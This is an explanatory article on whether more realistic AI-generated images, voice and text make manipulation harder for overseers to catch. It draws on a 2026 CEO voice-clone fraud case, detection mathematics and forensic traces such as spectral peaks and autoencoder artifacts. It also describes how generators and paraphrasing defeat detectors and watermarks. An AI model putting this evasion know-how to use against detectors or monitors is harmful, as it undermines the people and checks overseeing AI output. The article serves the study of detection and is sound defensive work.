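# Does greater generative fidelity make AI manipulation harder or easier for overseers to catch?

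## What fidelity, manipulation and detection mean

*Generative fidelity* is how closely AI-generated images, video, speech and text match the real or competent human material they imitate. An *overseer* is any person, institution or AI system whose job is to catch manipulation, such as a viewer, a content moderator, a forensic examiner or a model that monitors other models. As fidelity rises, AI-made deception may do more harm when it works, escape notice more often, or both, but better generation can also sometimes help overseers.

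A recent fraud case illustrates most of these terms. On November 5, 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced an indictment against three men now awaiting extradition from Spain and the United Kingdom, in *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). According to court documents described in ABC News's *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the defendants allegedly emailed company accounting departments, posing as the chief executive and asking for help with a confidential transaction. On a follow-up phone or video call, they allegedly used AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes face. The fake executive then referred the employee to someone posing as a lawyer at a major firm, who gave instructions for wiring the money. Prosecutors allege that the group targeted thousands of companies over more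 than a year and a half and took about $129 million.

### Perceptual and statistical fidelity

The cloned voice had to convince an accountant on a phone call, but it did not have to pass a laboratory's analysis of the recording. *Perceptual fidelity* is how closely a system's outputs resemble real material to people who look at, listen to or read them. *Statistical fidelity* is how closely the distribution of those outputs matches that of real material, including in ways no person can perceive.

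Total variation distance (TV) puts a number on that difference. It runs from 0, when two probability distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap at all. *What makes an image realistic?* (2024) equates perfect realism with zero divergence between the two distributions, since nothing then separates a generated item from a real one. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2017) gives the link to detection. Suppose an ideal guesser, who knows both distributions completely, sees a single item that is equally likely to be real or fake. The guesser is right with probability

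½ + ½ × TV.

An ideal guesser is right 50% of the time at a total variation distance (TV) of 0 and 60% of the time at 0.2. Human viewers and trained detectors have less information than the ideal guesser, so they can't do better and usually do worse.

An image can have much more of one kind of fidelity than the other. *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (Rafi, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) reports on neural networks trained to separate photographs of faces from faces made by StyleGAN, a 2019 generator. The networks came close to 100% accuracy on test images, although people struggle to tell generated images from real ones. The generated images contained a *trace*, or artifact, which is a measurable regularity that the generating process leaves in its output and which may be invisible. The test favored the networks because they had trained on images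 from the same generator. In practice, detectors often have to classify fakes from a generator missing from their training data, a change known as *generator shift*.

Statistical fidelity also depends on what the test measures. Arthur and Schwartz (2026), in *Repurposing Image Diffusion Models for Adversarial Synthetic Structured Data*, used the network inside the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce fake census records, each laid out as a tiny picture. The records scored in the mid-80s on a standard statistical audit. Yet even with the best layout, about 12% of the rows broke basic logic, for example by listing negative capital gains. An audit that checked only the columns would pass this data despite those errors.

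### Origin, content and conduct

An overseer listening to the fake executive's call could ask whether a machine made the voice (*origin*), whether what the voice says is false or manipulative (*content*), and whether someone is using it to deceive (*conduct*). On that call the answer to all three is yes. Whether a machine made the lawyer's voice on the other call is less clear. According to ABC News, prosecutors accuse the three defendants of using AI to impersonate both executives and attorneys, but its account of the calls mentions AI only for the chief executive and says one defendant played the lawyer using a handwritten script. Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI to help steal*, reports that the group also used AI to look and sound like the lawyers. If the lawyer's voice was unaltered, a perfect origin detector would have correctly labelled that call human,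 even though the call was part of a fraud.

Machine generation, misleading content and intent to deceive also don't always occur together. Someone who can no longer speak may talk through a clone of their old voice, which is machine-made but not deceptive. A genuine photograph with a false caption is misleading even though no generator made it. And a person who believes a fake video is real may forward it without meaning to deceive anyone.

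Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) insist on keeping such claims separate in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of ways to verify images and video. A valid signed record of a file's history can show who handled it without showing that the depicted event took place. They note that a positive result from a detector "says little about source or intent". If the result is negative, the item could still have come from a generator the detector does not cover.

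For fraud, the conduct question may be the most useful of the three. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) presents a short scripted video call in which a fake chief executive demands an urgent transfer, and marks the warning signs in the transcript. The caller wants to skip the normal approval process and keep the deal quiet. When the employee proposes checking with the finance chief, the caller says there is no time. These signs are all in what the caller says, so a better voice clone or more realistic video would not remove them. This is a promising proposal, but the paper does not show that annotators would agree on the signs or that watching for them prevents more fraud. Some of the signs can also appear in legitimate calls, since honest executives are sometimes in a hurry.

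Whether a person or a machine produced the content often matters least for written arguments, because either can write a sound argument or a dishonest one. The overseer needs to follow the reasoning well enough to find the flaw. The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between the system producing an output and the overseer judging it. Researchers in *scalable oversight* look for methods that let weaker people or models reliably supervise stronger AI systems.

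### Manipulation and persuasion

*Manipulation* is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. *Persuasion*, in the narrow sense, is influence by open and honest argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, similarly describes manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion as giving them honest arguments so that they truly endorse their new beliefs.

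Studies define these terms differently, which affects how their results should be read. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for every attempt to change a belief or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that circumvents a person's capacity to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and deception is one kind of manipulation. The study's measure of "persuasive efficacy" therefore includes changes of mind caused by honest evidence as well as those caused by manipulation. The study records how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how well it persuades.

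Philosophers have objected to all of these definitions. According to *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), "bypassing rationality" covers both too much and too little. People accept much of what others tell them without consciously reasoning about it, but ordinary testimony isn't manipulation. Requiring manipulation to be hidden is also a problem, because someone may recognize a guilt trip and still give in to it.

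The fake executive is clearly manipulative because he lies about who he is, but less clear cases are harder to measure. An experimenter who generated half the clips in a test knows which half is fake, whereas whether a chatbot's emotional appeal counts as manipulative depends on the labeller's definition. Any score for catching manipulation therefore depends on that definition too.

### Catch rates and false alarms

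The *catch rate* is the share of manipulated items that an overseer detects, and the *miss rate* is the share the overseer misses. The *false alarm rate* is the share of genuine items that the overseer wrongly flags. In studies that test only for origin, "manipulated" means machine-made.

Both rates are necessary, as a small listening study shows. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) played people voice clips of the kind used in phone scams. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human, so a majority vote caught at most 25% of the fakes. Most also took five of the eight human clips for AI, a false alarm rate of 62.5%. The false alarms show that listeners were suspicious of the wrong voices rather than simply too trusting. This was partly because the researchers had built stumbles and hesitations into many of the AI clips, which listeners heard as human. Sixteen clips are too few to say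 how well people do in general.

Most automated detectors give each item a suspicion score and flag those that score above a threshold the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine items. *AUROC* summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine item, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

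A detector with a high AUROC can have a poor catch rate at the threshold an operator would choose. Suppose the scores of real and fake items form two bell curves of equal width, and the AUROC is 0.95. If the operator will tolerate false alarms on at most 1% of genuine items, the detector catches only half of the fakes. For this reason, *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) emphasizes the catch rate at a 1% false alarm rate, and warns that a detector with a strong AUROC can be unusable at a conservative threshold.

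The threshold also affects how higher fidelity shows up in the data. When fakes become harder to separate from real items, an operator can keep the false alarm rate steady and catch fewer fakes, or keep the catch rate steady and flag more real items. Comparing catch rates on an old and a new generator is therefore not very informative unless the false alarm rate is the same for both.

### The base-rate problem

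Tests of detectors often use about as many fakes as real items. Outside the laboratory fakes are usually rare, so a larger share of the flagged items are genuine. If 100 of 100,000 items are fake, a detector with a 95% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate flags 95 of the fakes and 4,995 of the 99,900 genuine items. About 2% of the 5,090 flagged items are fake.

The general formula, which Jia and colleagues also give, is

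share of flags that are right = (base rate × catch rate) ÷ (base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate).

A better catch rate barely helps here. Catching all 100 fakes would leave the share of flagged items that are fake at about 2%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%.

Real detectors have this problem too. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single image detector with an ensemble, which combines the scores of several detectors. If 1% of images are synthetic, about 57% of the single detector's alerts would be correct, but only 13% of the ensemble's would be, because the ensemble's false alarm rate was more than nine times as high.

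One remedy is to check only where fakes are more common. Ho and colleagues consider a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and leaves 99% of legitimate interactions undisturbed. When one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, 8.3% of its interventions are justified, or about eleven false alarms for each attack stopped. When one in 100 is an attack, 47.6% are justified. A company that checks only requests for large transfers may move from the first situation towards the second without improving its detector.

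### Counting undetected harm

Simple accounting puts the effects of fidelity on one scale:

undetected harm = attempts × harm per uncaught attempt × (1 − catch rate).

Harm per uncaught attempt is an average that includes undetected attempts that fool nobody, so it depends on how convincing the fakes are. This average can be far smaller than the loss to each victim. Greig lists six victims in the impersonation case who lost between $2.6 million and $11.5 million each, but $129 million spread over thousands of targeted companies comes to tens of thousands of dollars per company.

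If higher fidelity raises the harm per uncaught attempt and lowers the catch rate, both changes increase total harm, and the formula shows which has the larger effect. The table shows 1,000 attempts against a strong overseer and a weak one. In each case, the catch rate drops by ten percentage points and the harm per uncaught attempt rises by 20%.

| Overseer | Catch rate | Misses | Harm per miss | Undetected harm |
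|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, before | 90% | 100 | $10,000 | $1.0 million |
| Strong, after | 80% | 200 | $12,000 | $2.4 million |
| Weak, before | 50% | 500 | $10,000 | $5.0 million |
| Weak, after | 40% | 600 | $12,000 | $7.2 million |

For the strong overseer, misses double and undetected harm grows 2.4-fold, mostly because of worse detection. The weak overseer's misses rise by only a fifth, and undetected harm grows 1.44-fold, with worse detection and greater harm contributing equally. The same ten-point drop in detection is therefore proportionally much worse for an overseer who was doing well. But the weak overseer has the larger increase in dollars, $2.2 million compared with $1.4 million for the strong one.

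Higher fidelity can also reduce total harm, but only if the catch rate rises enough to outweigh the greater harm from each uncaught attempt. If that harm goes up by 20%, misses have to fall by more than a sixth. An overseer that catches 90% of attempts would have to catch more than 91.7%, and one that catches 50% would have to catch more than 58.3%.

The formula treats the number of attempts as fixed, although cheap and convincing generation may attract more attackers, and a higher catch rate may deter some. Multiplying averages from separate experiments can also mislead. If the fakes that a detector misses are also the most convincing ones, each miss does more harm than the average fake, and the calculated total is too low. The formula also omits damage that can't be attributed to any single attempt, such as the loss of public trust in information that the *International AI Safety Report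 2026* describes.

An alert that arrives after the employee has wired the money should not count as a catch, because detecting a fake late may not undo its effect. Ho and colleagues measure the time between a defence's intervention and the moment the victim can complete the attacker's request, and they give no credit for a warning that comes after the victim has complied.

The formula omits the disruption that false alarms cause. An overseer who blocked every call would have a catch rate of 100% and no undetected harm, but nobody could use the phone. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much disruption each one causes. Ho and colleagues point out that more may be acceptable when an alarm prompts a callback before a high-value transfer than when it blocks a routine call.

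## Mathematical limits on telling generated material from real

Better generators can lower the catch rate by an amount that depends partly on how closely their output matches the statistical distribution of real material. The total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions limits how well any possible detector can tell generated material from real.

### The best possible detector

Suppose a detector sees only how a text message ends. In this invented example, real and generated messages differ slightly.

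| Message ends with | Real | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| No punctuation | 40% | 30% |
| Exclamation mark | 30% | 30% |
| Full stop | 30% | 40% |

TV is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs. Here the differences are 10, 0 and 10 percentage points, so TV is 0.1.

If half of all messages come from a generator, the best strategy is to guess "real" when there is no punctuation, guess "generated" when there is a full stop, and toss a coin when there is an exclamation mark. This strategy is right 55% of the time for both real and generated messages. No rule can do better, because this one already picks the more likely source for each ending. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives the general result the same way. For any item, the best guesser errs only when the less likely source produced it, so the smallest possible error is half the overlap between the two distributions.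 The overlap is 1 − TV, so the best accuracy is (1 + TV) ÷ 2, which is the formula given earlier for the ideal guesser.

Perfect detection needs a total variation distance (TV) of 1, which means neither source can produce an item the other could. Schnell points out that even if an essay is unusually polished for a student, that doesn't prove a machine wrote it.

At the other extreme, TV is 0. Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, prove that no detector can then beat always guessing the commoner class. The argument is short:

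1. Take any detector, and let *a* be the share of real items it flags.
2. Generated items have the same distribution, so it flags the same share of them.
3. If a share *g* of all items are generated, its accuracy is *g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *a*).
4. This is a weighted average of *g* and 1 − *g*, so it can't exceed the larger of the two.

If 90% of items are real, the best possible accuracy is 90%, and calling everything real achieves it without catching a single fake.

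When fakes are rare, calling everything real can be the most accurate strategy well before the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated material reaches 0. If one text message in ten comes from a generator, 27 of every 31 messages ending in a full stop are real. The most accurate guess is then "real" for every message, even though the endings still carry some information.

### Ceilings on AUROC and catch rates

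At any threshold, the catch rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most TV, a result that *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) restates. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC, which is the area under a plot of catch rate against false alarm rate. The curve can't rise more than TV above the diagonal or go above 100%, so the area is at most

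½ + TV − TV² ÷ 2.

At a TV of 0.1 this is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595.

| TV | Best accuracy (half fakes) | Ceiling on AUROC | Ceiling on catch rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.995 | 91% |

Even an ideal detector may fall short of the AUROC ceiling. In the text-message example, the ideal detector's AUROC is 0.565. It would reach the ceiling of 0.595 if 10% of each kind of message, generated and real, contained something never found in the other kind, and the remaining 90% of each had the same distribution.

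The last column matters most to someone screening large volumes of material. Catching 90% of fakes at a 1% false alarm rate requires a total variation distance of at least 0.89, so a generator can seriously hamper screening even when its output is still quite different from real material.

All of this is proven, but it is an assumption that better generators lower TV. Sadasivan and colleagues tested that assumption only in two small cases. They trained small neural networks on artificial three-token sequences, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and it fell as the networks grew. They also compared web text with text from four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. There are too many possible texts to estimate the probability of each, so they sorted all tokens (words or pieces of words) into five groups and compared the sequences of groups. The TV between these sequences also fell as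 the models grew. But grouping tokens can hide differences and can't create any, so these estimates are of a lower bound on the true TV, which may not have fallen with it.

*Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) makes a similar argument about faces. Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, have better Fréchet inception distance (FID) scores than GANs, an older family of generators. The paper infers that their total variation distance from real images is smaller too. That doesn't follow, because FID compares the averages and spread of certain image features, and two distributions can match on those without overlapping at all. Experiments by Aczel and colleagues show that the two measures can disagree. Their generated blood-cell images had a better FID than their generated handwritten digits (9.4 against 15.0), yet the strongest detector was right on essentially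 100% of the blood cells and 96% of the digits.

A detector's accuracy gives a lower bound on TV. If a detector classifies a share *A* of a balanced test set correctly, TV must be at least 2*A* − 1, subject to sampling error. Rafi and colleagues reported near-perfect accuracy on StyleGAN faces, which implies a TV close to 1. They also removed most of the information from images and trained new classifiers on what was left. Using only the positions of 68 facial landmarks, the best classifier still distinguished real faces from those of StyleGAN2, a 2020 generator, with 78% accuracy, which implies a TV of at least 0.57. Classifiers also reached 78% accuracy in distinguishing photographs from images made by a 2023 version of Midjourney after both were shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels.

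These generators were far from the TV of 0 that the impossibility proof needs, although people found their output convincing. Current ones may be closer. The figures also describe two particular collections of images, and a classifier may exploit differences in how researchers gathered or processed each one. Chance accuracy would also be inconclusive because, as Rafi and colleagues note, another classifier might succeed where theirs failed. A generator that returned slightly altered copies of real images would also leave every classifier at chance, without having learned to make new images.

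Developers can also raise TV by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the output. Attackers can lower it again by rewording the output. In one test by Sadasivan and colleagues, rewording cut the detection rate for watermarked text from 99.3% to 9.7%.

### Collecting more samples

A detector that is right 55% of the time is nearly useless on one message, but it can be very accurate when its results on a thousand messages are combined. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) makes this reply to the impossibility argument, using the example of a social media account that belongs to either a person or a bot. Suppose the overseer runs a test that is 55% accurate on both kinds of post and goes with the majority of the results. If the errors are independent, the verdict is right about 84% of the time with 101 posts and over 99.9%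 of the time with 1,001. As long as TV is above 0 for a single post, the TV between collections of posts approaches 1 as the collections grow.

The number of posts needed rises quickly as fidelity improves. For a verdict that is right 99% of the time, a majority vote needs about 540 posts at a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1 and about 54,000 at a TV of 0.01. The general result of Chakraborty and colleagues also scales with 1 ÷ TV². Some differences take far fewer posts to detect. For example, if 10% of a bot's posts contained a phrase that no person would write, a sample of 44 posts would include at least one of them 99% of the time.

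A few samples may not be enough for any detector to reliably tell machine text from human text. A theorem in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on the total variation distance (TV) between collections of machine and human text. With ten independent items and a TV of 0.1 for each, the collection's TV can't exceed 0.65, so even an ideal detector is right at most 83% of the time. The theorem also covers machine text mixed with human-like text. If half the text is human-like, the overseer needs four times as many items for the same guarantee.

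Chakraborty and colleagues found that real detectors did better on longer passages, as expected. On text from models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, AUROC rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as passages got longer. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but longer passages still helped. They also found that a simple word-count classifier went from an AUROC of 0.73 on single passages to 0.97 on pairs, which seems too large a gain to come from the extra passage alone. If the scores form bell curves of equal width, a second independent passage should raise 0.73 only to about 0.81, so the classifier trained on pairs was probably better for some other reason as well.

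### When the samples are not independent

Posts from one account share an author, and often a topic or a prompt, so a detector that misjudges one post is more likely to misjudge the next. Even a modest correlation between errors greatly reduces the benefit of combining verdicts across posts. If the correlation is 0.1, the majority verdict is right about 62% of the time with 101 posts, and still about 62% with 1,001.

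Chakraborty and colleagues prove a second theorem for dependent samples, but it assumes that the samples fall into groups that are independent of one another. If all the samples belong to a single group, the number needed for detection grows with the number collected, and the theorem no longer guarantees detection.

A detector can also misjudge the same person's writing repeatedly. Schnell describes a 2023 test in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-generated, and the essays that all seven flagged had especially predictable wording. A student who writes predictably probably does so in every essay, so testing more of that student's essays would strengthen a false accusation.

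*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* argues that the earlier theory, including the many-samples reply, mistakenly assumes one known distribution of human writing. The distribution varies from person to person, and the overseer usually doesn't know it for the person under suspicion. The machine's distribution is easier to study, because a detector's designer can query the model. Schnell argues that a general-purpose detector has to work for every plausible pairing of a human writer and a machine, so excellent test results on one pairing are weak evidence about the rest.

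Overseers cannot always collect more samples. An overseer can prompt a suspicious chatbot repeatedly, as *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) observes, but a teacher may have only one essay, and an accountant who gets a video call from a fake executive has only that call. The video may contain thousands of frames, but they all show the same face and come from the same software, so they are far from independent.

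### Why richer output can be easier to catch

Extra detail can't hurt an ideal detector, which can ignore it. The total variation distance between real and fake videos is therefore at least as large as the distance between shrunken copies of those videos, or between their soundtracks alone. A detector needs both sound and picture to catch a fake clip in which the voice and the face each match real recordings perfectly but the lips move out of time with the words.

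Rafi and colleagues' results fit this reasoning. As they shrank the StyleGAN2 faces, accuracy fell from 99.8% at 64 × 64 pixels to 86% at 16 × 16, 58% at 4 × 4 and 53% at a single pixel.

Richer material also gives the generator more to get right. Aczel and colleagues trained a separate diffusion model on each of 19 image collections, ranging from handwritten digits to photographs of food. They trained six detectors on each model's output, from a network with about 40,000 parameters to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 11 million. They measured a collection's complexity by how well it compressed, since repetitive images shrink much more than varied ones. The table gives some results for 32 × 32 pixel images.

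| Collection | Compressed size (share of original) | Average accuracy of six detectors | Fully retrained ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.40 | 76.3% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 0.53 | 98.0% | 100% |
| Skin lesions | 0.54 | 98.8% | 100% |
| Abdominal scans | 0.72 | 80.4% | 96.8% |
| Food | 0.75 | 84.8% | 99.9% |

On average, fakes were easiest to catch at medium complexity. Aczel and colleagues argue that this is because generators copy simple images almost perfectly, while the variety in very complex collections hides their mistakes. At medium complexity, generators make mistakes that stand out.

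The second half of that explanation applies mostly to weak detectors. The smallest network was right on only 58% of the food images, but the retrained ResNet-18 was right on 99.9%, so the images did contain detectable mistakes. Color may matter as much as complexity. The retrained ResNet-18 scored at least 99.8% on every color collection and fell below 99% only on grayscale ones, including the four simplest.

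Aczel and colleagues also varied the resolution of the abdominal scans. Accuracy improved slightly from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64 pixels, and all the detectors did very well at 128 × 128. But they trained a new generator for each size, and FID got worse as the images grew. The gain therefore reflects both the extra detail and the generator's poorer output at larger sizes, and a better generator might remove much of it. Even 128 × 128 pixels is much smaller than a phone photograph. The study also used only one type of generator and didn't test images made from text prompts.

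In practice, detectors also do not always use the extra detail. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, people became more accurate as video resolution rose, but most of the automated detectors did not.

Aczel and colleagues expect detectors to fail eventually, as generators approach perfect imitation. Their proof covers the case of perfect imitation, but neither the proof nor their experiments show that generators will reach it.

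### Checking claims against facts

The limits so far apply to telling whether a message is generated or real. An overseer checking whether a claim is false can compare it with information outside the message, so the mathematics is different.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and reports the result. An honest reporter and a liar who always reports the opposite will each say "heads" half the time. If an overseer has only the reports, the total variation distance (TV) between honest and dishonest reports is 0, and no detector can beat guessing. If the overseer can also see the coin, TV is 1 and every lie is caught, because the report matches the coin only when the reporter is honest. If the overseer has a blurry camera that shows the correct side 80% of the time, TV is 0.6 and the best accuracy is 80%. A more realistic voice would not help the liar in any of these cases.

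An accountant can check a call that seems to come from an executive by hanging up and calling the executive on a known number. This works as well against a perfect voice clone as against a poor one. This kind of check fails when the overseer has no independent access to the facts, and fraudsters have good reason to prevent such access, for example by insisting that a deal is too confidential to discuss with anyone else. Some claims, such as those about a caller's feelings, may have no record to check. Comparing claims with facts also misses manipulation that uses only true statements, like a sales pitch that leaves out the product's drawbacks. The overseer also has to understand a claim well enough to check it, which may get harder as the gap between the AI's capabilities and the overseer's grows.

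Asking questions can help an overseer judge both a text's origin and its content. Schnell contrasts a detector, which has to judge a finished text, with an interrogator, who can choose each question based on the last answer. The same formula for best accuracy applies, but the total variation distance (TV) now depends on the questions, so a good interrogator picks ones that an honest speaker and an impostor would answer differently.

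*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) represents a language model by the set of statements it can produce, and the truth by an unknown set from a list of candidates. A detector succeeds if its verdict on whether the model ever produces a falsehood eventually becomes correct and stays correct. If the detector learns only from true statements, this is impossible for most lists of candidates, even with unlimited computing power. For example, suppose a model can assert every statement in an endless numbered sequence, and either all of them are true or only the first *N* are, for some unknown *N*. However many true examples the detector has seen, it can't tell whether the sequence contains false statements further on.

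If an expert labelled even one statement from the list as false, that would settle the question. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is always possible in their setting when the detector has labelled examples of both true and false statements. The labels give it independent information about the facts, which it otherwise lacks. But the detector judges the model as a whole, not any particular claim, and there is no limit on how long it may take. The proof also assumes that every label is correct and does not establish how many labels a detector would need.

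## The traces generators leave and which of them disappear

A total variation distance above 0 means that real and generated material differ somewhere, but an examiner still has to find the difference. Most forensic methods look for the trace that one step in the generating process leaves. That trace can fade when developers improve the step, vanish when they replace it, or last for years when nobody has a reason to change the step.

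### Seams, flicker and pulse in face swaps

Early face-swap software generated a new face, pasted it into an existing video frame and blended the edges. The face and the rest of the frame came from different sources, so their noise, sharpness and compression did not match. Face X-ray, a detector from 2020, outlined the seam between them. It was trained on pairs of real photographs blended together, so it did not depend on the quirks of any one generator. But it still needed a seam, and a system that generates the whole frame at once doesn't leave one.

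The same software usually processed each frame separately, so small errors in the position, lighting or texture of the face changed from frame to frame and made it flicker. Detectors measured this by tracking points on the face or by comparing each frame with a prediction from the previous one. Newer video generators produce many frames together and learn from real clips, which don't flicker, so training directly penalizes flicker. Viewers also notice it, which gives developers another reason to remove it.

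Pulse looked like a more durable trace. Each heartbeat sends blood into the face and slightly changes the color of the skin, and software can recover the rhythm from ordinary video. Intel announced a detector based on this signal in 2022, on the assumption that a fake face would have no coherent pulse. In 2025 researchers at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and Humboldt University in Berlin reported that good face swaps do have a pulse. The swapped face had the heart rate of the person in the source video, because the software had copied the tiny color changes along with the expressions. A face swap can therefore have a pulse without anyone trying to add one. A fully generated person has no source video to copy a pulse from, so the result doesn't show whether the signal is still useful there.

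### How upsampling produces peaks in the spectrum

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators until about 2021, build a picture by repeatedly enlarging it, a process called upsampling. The StyleGAN model in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) turns 100 numbers into a 1,024 × 1,024 image. A common way to double the length of a row of values is to insert a zero after each value and fill the gaps with a learned filter.

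Suppose every pixel in a row should have a brightness of 100. With the zeros inserted, the row is 100, 0, 100, 0. A filter that adds half of each neighbor to every value turns this into 100 everywhere. If training ends with a weight of 0.49 instead of 0.5, the row becomes 100, 98, 100, 98, a difference no viewer would notice.

A Fourier transform makes the ripple obvious. It describes an image as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each frequency. The ripple swings one brightness level either side of 99, and over 1,024 pixels those swings add up to 1,024 at a single frequency. Random noise with a typical size of five levels mostly cancels out, adding up to about 5 × √1,024 = 160. The ripple is therefore more than six times as strong as the noise in the spectrum, even though it is a fifth as large at any one pixel.

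This happens with any picture, as *Explicit Use of Fourier Spectrum in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) explains. Let *x* be a row of *N* values with spectrum *X*, and let *X′* be the spectrum of the row of 2*N* values after zero insertion. The zeros contribute nothing to the sum, so

*X′*(*k*) = Σ *x*(*n*) e^(−2πi*k*·2*n* ÷ 2*N*) = Σ *x*(*n*) e^(−2πi*kn* ÷ *N*) = *X*(*k*).

*X* repeats after *N* frequencies, so the longer row contains the original spectrum twice. The second copy introduces high frequencies that don't belong in the enlarged image, and the filter has to remove them. Each later doubling stretches whatever the filter misses. A ripple that repeats every two pixels will repeat every four after the next doubling and every eight after another, which produces peaks at regular intervals in the spectrum. Zhang and colleagues described this periodic grid in 2019, according to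 *Model Synthesis for Zero-Shot Model Attribution* (2023).

*Leveraging Frequency Analysis* tested whether upsampling causes the traces by training three versions of StyleGAN on photographs of bedrooms, each with a different upsampling method. Smoother methods left weaker traces, as expected if it does. Developers had already adopted some smoother methods to remove visible checkerboard patterns from the pictures. This worked, but the traces were still detectable in the frequency spectrum.

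*On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (2021) concluded that upsampling alone can't explain the mismatch between generated and real images. It found that zero insertion tends to create checkerboard patterns, while smoother upsampling methods bias a generator towards too little fine detail. Learned filters could correct the checkerboards if training penalized errors in the spectrum.

Detectors can use the overall shape of an image's spectrum instead of looking for individual peaks. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, describes an early method that reduces the two-dimensional spectrum to a single curve of strength at each frequency and gives that curve to a classifier. *Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020), the paper behind that method, also proposed penalizing generators during training when their images' spectra differ from those of real images. So a developer who measures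 this trace can reduce it, though ordinary training does much less to reduce it.

### What changed with diffusion models

Detectors built around GAN traces do much worse on images from diffusion models. *Do Transformations Reveal the Truth?* (2026) attributes this to diffusion models' step-by-step removal of noise, which it says doesn't share the upsampling or spectral characteristics of GANs. That claim is too strong for latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, the most common kind. These remove noise from a small compressed version of the image, and then a decoder enlarges the result to full size. The decoder leaves its own spectral traces, which *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) describes as similar to those of GANs but subtler, and only sometimes present. A detector trained on GAN traces can therefore miss the decoder's traces even when they are present.

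The compression step leaves a trace as well. When someone uses latent diffusion to change part of a photograph, the whole photograph goes through the autoencoder, the pair of networks that compresses the image and then decodes it. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) found that this shifts the spectrum even in unedited regions, and that the autoencoder accounts for 97% of the shift in the background. The detectors in the study relied heavily on this shift and largely failed to identify which part of the picture was synthetic. An overseer therefore can't tell from such a detector's alert whether someone removed a lamppost or added a person.

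A different group of detectors seems to use another trace altogether. They take a vision foundation model, a large network pretrained on general images, and add a simple classifier. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, trained such classifiers on fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone, and they still worked well on much newer generators. To find out why, the researchers ran three tests:

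1. They partly converted 1,000 real photographs into noise and had a diffusion model restore them. The results looked almost identical to the originals, but the detector soon began to classify them as fake. It can't have been reacting to visible mistakes such as extra fingers.
2. They made hybrids with the coarse structure of one version and the fine detail of the other. The verdict mostly followed the coarse structure. The trace was therefore in the low and middle frequencies, well away from the classic GAN peaks.
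3. They passed real photographs through the autoencoder alone. The detector still recognized 95.5% as real, down from 97.9%, so it mostly ignored the trace that Nebioglu and colleagues studied.

PixelDiT, a generator from November 2025, has no autoencoder and works directly on pixels. The two best classifiers that Cozzolino and colleagues trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 still separated its images from real ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC that rounds to 1.00. Evidently, some detectable trace doesn't depend on the decoder, though the researchers say they can't yet explain where it comes from. The restored photographs varied less than the originals, which suggests that diffusion models don't reproduce the full variety of real images, but the researchers examined this only in two versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022.

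Detector designers still use the spectrum. The detector in *AIGI-26* (2026), a benchmark of modern generators, has a component that compares the strength and phase of waves across 16 frequency bands and four directions. It first shrinks large images to 128 pixels on the longer side. This discards the finest detail, where the classic peaks are strongest, so the component must rely on coarser differences.

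### Reconstruction error

Diffusion models also allow a test that doesn't need a known pattern. DIRE, a 2023 detector, converts an image into noise, has a diffusion model rebuild it, and measures how much the rebuilt version differs from the original. The model usually rebuilds generated images more accurately than real ones.

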